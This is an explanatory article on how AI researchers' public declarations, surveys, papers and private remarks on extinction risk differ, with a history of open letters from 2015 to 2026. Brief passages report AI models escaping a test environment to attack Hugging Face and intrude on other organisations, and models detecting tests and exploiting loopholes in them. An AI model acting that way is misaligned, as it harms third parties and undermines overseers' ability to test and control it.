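# Public statements and published views of AI researchers on AI risk: how far they differ and how the difference is measured

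## What is being compared, and what counts as a gap

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and how worried they seem depends on the source. In May 2023, many of the field's best-known scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published AI papers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a comparably severe outcome at 5%. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked another large sample for their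 single biggest worry about AI, about 3% named existential risk.

The three figures come from different groups of people, who responded to different prompts. Taken alone, the signed sentence would suggest that extinction is a leading concern of the profession, and the last figure would suggest that it is a marginal one. Either conclusion treats its source as a measure of a single quantity, "what AI researchers think". How much of the disagreement is explained by the differences in groups and prompts is disputed.

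### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. People could survive the second kind of outcome, so it matters whether a source includes it. Grace and colleagues asked about both, using the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2023 signatories endorsed a sentence about extinction only. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted free-text answers into categories, and their category of existential risk includes fears of "catastrophic or irreversible harm" from advanced AI. Time limits also vary. Grace and colleagues used three versions of their extinction question, and only one has a limit of 100 years. Researchers often call their own estimate of the probability of such an outcome their "p(doom)", usually without saying which definition or time limit they mean.

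Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Grace and colleagues asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a more demanding standard that is met when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. O'Donovan and colleagues used the term AGI but didn't define it, so the 51% of their respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable may have had quite different machines in mind. Unclear definitions also affect claims about whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that its latest model represents AGI, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% thought it unlikely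 or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Those members may have been wrong, or OpenAI may be using a less demanding definition than they did, but we can't tell which without knowing what each meant by AGI.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, with little human involvement. The main worry is that if each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities could grow faster than people can test and correct the systems. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to judge one version of this argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

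Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. There are few of them because the models are very large and expensive to train. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this gives these firms unusual power over the public debate as well as the technology.

### Four kinds of record

**Public statements** are texts or speeches for the public or for governments: open letters, declarations by institutions, interviews and company essays. A few people usually draft a letter, and the others sign it unchanged. According to its preamble, the 2023 statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many people share that concern. The organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the names are good evidence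 that these people endorsed the sentence. Not all of them are AI researchers. The list separately labels some as "other notable figures", including a US congressman, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

It is harder to tell why people signed. The sentence contains no probability, and a person who puts extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 50%. Some evidence on motives comes from another 2023 open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed,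 and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, and one thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign. It still shows that people can sign a long letter without believing what it says, though a one-sentence statement gives them less to disagree with.

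**Survey answers** come from researchers, but a survey team chooses the questions and decides whom to ask. The results then reach journalists and policymakers as averages and percentages. Surveys can reach people who never speak in public, and they show how widely views are spread, but they are weaker evidence of settled belief. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and have, as far as they know, no unusual skill at forecasting. Some respondents may never have estimated the probability of extinction before taking the survey. Other researchers decline to take part, so the 5% figure leaves out their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined after reading the questions in the same survey because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

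**Papers**, including preprints and technical reports, are what researchers write for other researchers. In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) argue that researchers need not believe the conclusions of their own papers. They call these conclusions "public avowals", meaning claims that scientists present to their colleagues as the outcome of their research, and think different standards apply to testimony to policymakers. A field makes progress partly because some researchers develop hypotheses that the evidence does not yet favour, and those researchers may have doubts about them too.

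Dang and Bright's historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who from 1907 to 1912 defended in print the theory that X-rays and gamma rays consist of neutral pairs of particles. In 1910 he wrote privately to his colleague Arnold Sommerfeld that the pair theory seemed to him the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". Two years later an experiment with crystals discredited the theory by showing that X-rays diffract, as waves do. Bragg had hedged in print as well, so his papers and letters perhaps differ less than Dang and Bright suggest. But the same caution applies to AI research. A paper which argues that advanced systems will seek power is not proof that its author expects them to. A paper that doesn't mention risk is even weaker evidence of its author's views, since a paper on a faster training method, for example, has no reason to include an estimate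 of extinction.

**Private remarks** are what researchers tell colleagues, or say anonymously, but do not say publicly under their own names. Outsiders usually learn of them from witnesses such as Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public post, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully with the press to sound reasonable, and voice their fears in private. Coxon was well placed to hear such talk, but he names none of these people and gives no count, so readers cannot check how common the behaviour is.

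Private remarks aren't necessarily a truer record of belief than public ones, because colleagues are also an audience, with their own habits of speech. Inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if an aircraft maker quoted the same odds. The speaker may therefore mean something less definite than the listener understands.

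### Who counts as an AI researcher

Before anyone can say what the field thinks, somebody has to decide who is in it. Survey teams have drawn the boundary in several ways. O’Donovan and colleagues describe three surveys besides their own and the one by Grace and colleagues:

| Survey | Population | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors with peer-reviewed work from the previous year in six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 |
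| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, an online archive of preprints, from 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260 |
| AAAI | Members of the society | 475 |
| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors of AI articles in the Web of Science database | 2,352 |
| Pew Research Center | People whom Pew classed as AI experts | 1,013 |

Sampling by peer-reviewed authorship leaves out company staff whose employers keep their work secret. The arXiv sample is broader and includes scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Even so, 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or the public sector, so employees of frontier companies can make up only part of that share.

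Whether their absence matters depends on what counts as expertise. Company staff see the most capable systems first, but they also have money and careers at stake. O’Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political interest in the technology they are assessing. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. With AI, it is not obvious who is closest. A university researcher who publishes on computer vision knows how neural networks behave, but may have had no contact with an unreleased frontier model.

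A similar problem arises with safety specialists, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. That could be a reason to give specialists' views more weight, but people who already feared AI are more likely to have become specialists. Grace and colleagues report that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. This may be because studying the risk raises people's estimates, or because people who are already worried study it more.

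Some forecasters have stopped relying on AI researchers alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with a strong record in forecasting. This panel may well predict better than a sample of AI researchers, but the panel's average forecast doesn't describe what AI researchers believe.

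### Four things people call a gap

"Gap" most often refers to the difference between the views of a few prominent speakers and those of the wider field. O'Donovan and colleagues are concerned with this gap when they object that public debate amplifies a small number of technology leaders and famous scientists. Measuring it requires an agreed population and the same question for both sides. The prominent speakers also disagree with one another. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers it effectively zero. A median of 5% is far from Yampolskiy's estimate and fairly close to LeCun's.

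Coxon's accusation is about a gap between what an executive tells the press and what the same executive tells colleagues. Showing this gap requires both remarks, made at roughly the same time. If they were made a year apart, the executive may have changed their mind.

A researcher's public statements can also differ from their papers. Andrew Barto, who signed the 2023 statement, is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Technical papers on that subject probably contain few warnings of extinction, so comparing them with the statement could show a gap for Barto, and the same method could show one for almost every other signatory with a technical career. The comparison is more informative when risk is relevant to the paper's subject, as in work on the behaviour of future systems or the safety report a company publishes with a new model.

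An organisation's official position can also differ from its members' views. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in public that Coxon was correct, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" for the number, so the estimate is his own and the "we" is one employee's account of what colleagues believe. The exchange alone does not reveal a gap between Anthropic and its staff, because chief executive Dario Amodei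 and other Anthropic executives had repeatedly warned of the dangers, as Reporter.gr notes. Comparing a poll of employees with the company's own published estimate would be a better test.

These gaps can run in opposite directions at once. Suppose an executive privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, tells a newspaper 10%, and works in a field where the median estimate is 5%. The executive has understated their own estimate, but a reader who takes the 10% as typical of the field will overestimate how worried researchers are.

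Some think public statements overstate how much risk most researchers see, because a small and unusually worried group does much of the talking. Others think they understate it, because insiders speak more mildly in public than they do to one another. A third view is that the records differ mainly because researchers were answering different questions. The same researcher could sign the 2023 statement, give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the greatest worry.

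## What organisations and scientific bodies have declared

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the best-known declaration on AI risk, but most of the other open letters and institutional texts since 2015 mention extinction only in passing or leave it out. Their requests range from more research to a worldwide prohibition.

### Research priorities and principles, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute took a draft letter to its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and then published it. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reproduces the full text, which is mostly about AI's benefits, including the possible eradication of disease and poverty. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's only word for danger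 is "pitfalls". A longer document attached to it goes further and discusses the concern of Eric Horvitz, then a research director at Microsoft, that people could one day lose control of superintelligent systems.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, circulated an open letter on robust AI research to find common ground between two camps. One regarded superintelligence as an existential risk. The other included Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought one-sided media attention to such risks was damaging the field. Both camps signed. Just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at first, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total later reached 11,251. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well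 as Yann LeCun and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Katja Grace, who leads the survey that produced the 5% median, also signed, as did Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer that survey.

Two years later the institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants drew up 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern matters such as research funding, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons, and only the last five are listed under longer-term issues. Principle 21, the one on existential risk, requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact" for all AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones.

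Principle 21 requires effort in proportion to expected impact, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A researcher who thinks the probability of extinction is practically zero can therefore accept it as requiring practically no effort, while one who puts the probability at 20% can take it to require an enormous programme of work. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve themselves recursively, and someone who doubts that such systems can exist can accept it without expecting to do anything. The signatories include LeCun, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. According to a California legislative resolution reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed, so researchers were just under a third of the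 signatories.

### The pause letter and the reply from AAAI leaders

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter was much more specific. It called for an immediate, public and verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It presented the dangers as questions, which readers could answer "no" without estimating a probability. The questions were whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

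The request was harder to agree with than the questions because it named an action, a duration and a threshold. The letter collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Sam Altman objected that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the signatories differed between texts depending on the ideas expressed. LeCun, for example, signed the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles but not the call for a pause.

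Within weeks, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI published their own letter, *Working together on our future with AI*. It describes benefits in areas such as health care and education, and acknowledges that AI systems can make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help bad actors and affect jobs. It doesn't mention extinction. It calls for a constructive, scientific approach and collaboration among everyone with a stake in AI, but not for a pause, and is often taken as a rebuke to the pause letter. Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed the AAAI leaders' letter in April and the extinction statement in May. The two texts are compatible, since the letter is about what AI systems were already doing and how researchers should respond, while the statement is about how seriously to take a possible future outcome.

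### The extinction statement and the British reply

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also said the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree about specifics. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time of publication. The Center for AI Safety later displayed a much longer list of signatories, which includes Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as the musician Grimes and a former prime minister of Nepal.

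DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the short statement did not explain what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought them, how to reduce them or who should do so. The signatories agreed only that reducing the risk "should be a global priority", which is a judgement about how much attention the risk deserves. The statement gives no probability, and a signatory may have reached that judgement mainly by noticing how few people were working on the problem. It also lists AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them.

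The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, was less careful in its press release. It headlined the release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" and described the signatories as a coalition "establishing" this risk as one of the world's most important problems. Neither phrase is in the sentence they signed. A journalist who worked from the press release would have started with a stronger claim than the signatories had endorsed.

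In July 2023 the British Computer Society (BCS), the United Kingdom's professional body for computing, organised a letter expressing the opposing view. The letter stated that AI is not an existential threat to humanity and will be a transformative force for good if people make the right critical decisions about its development and use. In an accompanying comment, the society's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, dismissed the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", a phrase that news reports repeated. Taylor (2023) counted more than 1,370 signatories, including company founders, chief executives and academics.

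The BCS letter is the only declaration discussed here that flatly denies an existential threat, but its optimism depends on demanding conditions. The signatories wanted professional and technical standards, a code of conduct for people who work on AI, international collaboration and properly funded regulation. People who signed the extinction statement would also support much of that list. The two groups disagree much more about how bad the worst outcome could be than about whether governments should act.

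### From prohibition to pacing

In October 2025, after several companies had made superintelligence an explicit goal, the Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. Extinction appears only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete and includes disempowerment, lost liberties and threats to national security.

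This wording is stronger than anything in the 2023 texts, but the conditions leave room for disagreement. The signatories don't say how broad the consensus must be or who would judge it. Someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem within a few years can sign with a short delay in mind, while someone who thinks the problem can't be solved would in effect be signing for a permanent ban. The Daily Beast quoted Russell, one of the signatories, as describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

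More than 800 public figures signed the letter at the start. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* listed Hinton among them, along with the former Trump aide Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The public could sign too, and the count has since passed 134,000. When it stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The total is evidence of public support, but it provides very little evidence of researchers' views.

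*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, was signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of companies that build advanced AI. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. At least seven of the first twenty people listed had also signed the extinction statement three years earlier, but the new statement does not mention extinction. It says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

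They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Wanting this option does not imply wanting to use it, and "may need" leaves open whether anyone will. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, wrote that the statement was not a call to pause, but the Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), reported it as an appeal to delay the release of the most advanced models.

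Signatories added 76 personal comments, which express a wider range of views than the statement itself. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the text helps to create shared knowledge of "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Both signed the same request, so the statement alone doesn't show which of them is closer to the average signatory. A missing signature isn't clear evidence of a person's views either. Altman did not sign, as enikos.gr noted, yet OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said in a podcast that leading companies could slow development to give others time to prepare.

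The letter of late August 2026 is about cyberattacks that use AI. It followed a summer in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, while Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The signatories warned of a "limited window" for strengthening cyber defences and predicted that attacks using AI "will become far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Unlike any of the statements about extinction, the letter makes a definite forecast with a short deadline, so readers could check by the following spring whether attacks had increased.

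The signatories asked governments to coordinate defence, share intelligence and provide funding, and asked frontier companies for responsible access to models, training and significant funding, though they suggested no amounts. They also said AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses, as CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported. The list that accompanies OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* names 128 signatories, all of them organisations. They include Hugging Face, General Motors, Visa and Zurich Insurance, but not Meta. A company's signature reflects a decision by its management, and most of these companies don't train frontier models.

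Press summaries also described this letter imprecisely. In an article about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, TheWrap (2026) described the letter as a call to prepare the world "for an age of AI superintelligence". A count of declarations about superintelligence based on news coverage would probably include the letter by mistake.

### How learned societies and academies take positions

Members of a learned society rarely vote on its statements, though people often cite them as the members' view. Members elect a president and a council, and the council or one of its committees speaks on policy. The American Physical Society has one of the more open procedures. A panel drafts a statement, members can comment on it, and the elected council of a few dozen people takes the final vote.

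The AAAI letter had less formal backing than that. Its 19 authors were current or former leaders of the society, and they wrote in their own names without a ballot of the membership. The society later surveyed its members about the future of AI research, and that survey is a better guide to their opinions. The BCS gathered signatures for its letter, which show individual support. But even if every signatory belonged to the society, they would make up about 2% of its roughly 70,000 members, and the views of the rest are unknown.

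The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, leaves policy statements to committees of volunteer experts. In June 2023 its Technology Policy Council issued *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies*. The council warned that generative AI could cause significant or even catastrophic harm, and that existing safeguards would probably not prevent it. It said no high-risk system should operate without clear safeguards, including human oversight. Most of the eight principles deal with nearer concerns, such as ownership of creative work, control over personal data and the correction of errors. The council didn't define "catastrophic", and ACM's roughly 100,000 members did not vote on the document before its release. Still, the document suggests that concern about catastrophe extends beyond activists and company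 heads to the scientific establishment.

The US National Academies appoint a committee for each study, check its members for conflicts of interest and send the draft to outside reviewers. The scientists elected to the academies don't vote on the result. This procedure favours narrow questions that evidence can settle. One such report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), concluded that the AI tools then available could help to design simple biological structures such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. That conclusion concerns particular tools at a particular time, so the report offers little evidence, either way, of the academies' opinion on human extinction.

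Scientists also issue joint research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment under its own heading, alongside headings for testing systems and predicting their effects on society. Because researchers can agree that a risk needs measuring while disagreeing about how large it is, agreement on priorities is easier to reach than agreement on probabilities and shouldn't be cited as evidence of it.

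### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of reports that is the closest thing AI has to an international scientific assessment. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and according to the report they had full discretion over its content.

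AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the report as finding that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, but are improving in relevant areas. Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts also found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that some find loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed before release, which makes it harder to confirm that current systems can't cause loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported only that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, though it went on to list the abilities that AI would still need.

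The report came out in February 2026, so its finding applies to the systems of that time and should not be quoted as an assessment of the models companies were running by the end of the year. The escapes and intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the summer happened after it was published. They do not meet the report's definition, because people regained control, but they involved acting outside a test environment without permission, which is one of the abilities in question.

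Besides loss of control, the report covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and effects on jobs. It also covers ordinary failures such as invented information, faulty code and misleading medical advice. No combination of current methods eliminates those failures entirely, according to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

Bengio chaired this assessment and also signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the call to prohibit superintelligence. The letters are mostly about systems that companies may build later, so they are consistent with the report's finding that current models could not escape human control.

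The table below compares the main declarations. Where organisers kept collecting signatures after launch, the signature count is the latest available unless the entry gives the number at launch.

| Declaration | Date | Signers | Risk named | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities letter | January 2015 | 11,251 people | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
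| Asilomar principles | 2017 | 5,720 people, 1,797 of them AI or robotics researchers | Existential risk, among many others | Mitigation in proportion to expected impact |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 31,810 people | Propaganda, job losses, loss of control | Six-month pause in training the largest systems |
| AAAI leaders' letter | April 2023 | 19 current and former leaders | Errors, bias, privacy, misuse, jobs | Scientific collaboration on responsible AI |
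| Extinction statement | May 2023 | More than 350 people at launch | Extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| ACM principles | June 2023 | A policy council | Harm up to "catastrophic" | Safeguards and human oversight for high-risk systems |
| BCS letter | July 2023 | More than 1,370 people | Denies an existential threat | Standards, a code of conduct, funded regulation |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | 134,015 people | Disempowerment, lost liberties, extinction | Prohibition until two conditions hold |
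| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | More than 100 contributing experts | Misuse, malfunction, future loss of control | None; it assesses evidence for governments |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,171 company employees | Loss of understanding and control | US support for tools to pace AI development |
| Cyber defence letter | August 2026 | 128 organisations | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Coordinated defence, funding, access to models |

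## The view that public warnings overstate what most researchers think

The people who write and sign open letters are a small part of the profession. Several critics argue that the warnings come from a few famous and unusually worried people, while most researchers have more ordinary concerns. These critics include Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and the rest of the University College London (UCL) team that surveyed more than 4,000 researchers; the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI; and the science writer Philip Ball.

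### A few loud voices

O'Donovan and colleagues call the ability to shape a debate "discursive power", and argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists hold most of it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how much attention one person can get. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball complained that journalists covered the post at length but hardly asked where its claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

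Open letters may have a similar effect. In 2023 Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also argue that the backing of famous scientists gives legitimacy to claims about extinction and attracts media attention.

Across the wider field, respondents to the UCL survey named malicious use, misinformation, jobs and bias as concerns more often than existential risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason why a well-informed person might agree. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before it made them much more productive. They expect AI to spread slowly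 for similar reasons, giving companies and regulators time to intervene, and they think most harm will come from how people use it. If they are right, job losses, inequality, discrimination and the concentration of power matter far more than a sudden catastrophe.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk in this sense isn't necessarily negligible. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan included existential threats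 among the "valid things to worry about".

It is hard to tell how many researchers share this outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had found their framework "widely shared, albeit implicitly", although a worldview centred on superintelligence dominates public discussion. This is an impression, not a count. They also describe the framework's core as a very weak claim, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI and not when they develop it. A researcher could accept this and still greatly fear the deployment of a much more capable system. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that researchers regard AI as normal technology, but about half of their respondents also agreed that AGI is inevitable. Researchers who name misuse as their greatest worry may also think superintelligence is possible.

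The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the framework's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The incidents of summer 2026 also count against the claim that risks arise at deployment, since the models that attacked Hugging Face and entered other organisations' systems did so while their developers were testing them.

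Critics think politicians respond to whichever warnings they hear most. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) points out that by the time of the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, existential risk had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech by the European Commission's president. But speeches are weaker evidence of influence than laws, and the EU, at least, also legislated on nearer harms. Its AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" AI, a category that covers uses such as hiring and access to welfare benefits.

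The last part of the argument is that concerns shared by researchers and the public are being neglected. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a survey of the British public and found that both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The groups agreed on these harms even though researchers were much more optimistic about AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to work with researchers on such problems "rather than speculating on future potential risks", and fear that the current debate alienates the public. Their findings do not show that governments neglect the shared concerns, because the survey didn't measure what governments do.

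### Unrepresentative or wrong?

Many people who think the warnings are unrepresentative also think they are mistaken. These are separate claims, since a minority can be right.

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the second claim. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, she said that scientific claims must be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". She also pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, which limits the ways an AI system could reach their controls. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving" and wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone legislates. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a bestselling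 book on human extinction from AI, thinks the details don't matter, because an AI that improved itself would find methods beyond human imagination. Khlaaf's complaint applies to this answer, because he could give it in response to any objection about how AI would kill people.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects to probability estimates of AI catastrophe, comparing two of them in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, while a larger study, with 89 people who had good forecasting records as well as other experts, put AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Véliz concludes that forecasters are "clueless", though she thinks the lower estimate is probably closer to the truth. The forecasts cover different outcomes and periods, which may explain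 some of the 80-fold difference, but probably not all of it.

### The certainty trough

The UCL team's theory of why confident voices in a debate may not be the best informed comes from *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), a chapter by a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. MacKenzie thought it too simple to expect that the people closest to a technology would trust it most and that people ignorant of it would fear it.

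His diagram plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the people who produce knowledge about it. Engineers who build and test a guidance system are fairly uncertain, because they know how much judgement goes into its accuracy figures. Officials who support the programme but don't do this work are the most certain, because they tend to take the figures at face value. They form the trough in the curve. Uncertainty is high again among people further away, who may distrust the whole programme. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe gives a similar example from the near end of the curve in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them."

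O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. Their evidence is thin. Respondents named a wide variety of worries, but each could still have been sure of their own opinion. A proper test would measure how confident people are and include those one step removed from research, such as investors and officials. The survey does allow a rough comparison between employers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the written answers, reports that about the same share of respondents worried about existential risk in industry as in universities. But industry is a broad category, and few of those respondents can have worked on frontier models.

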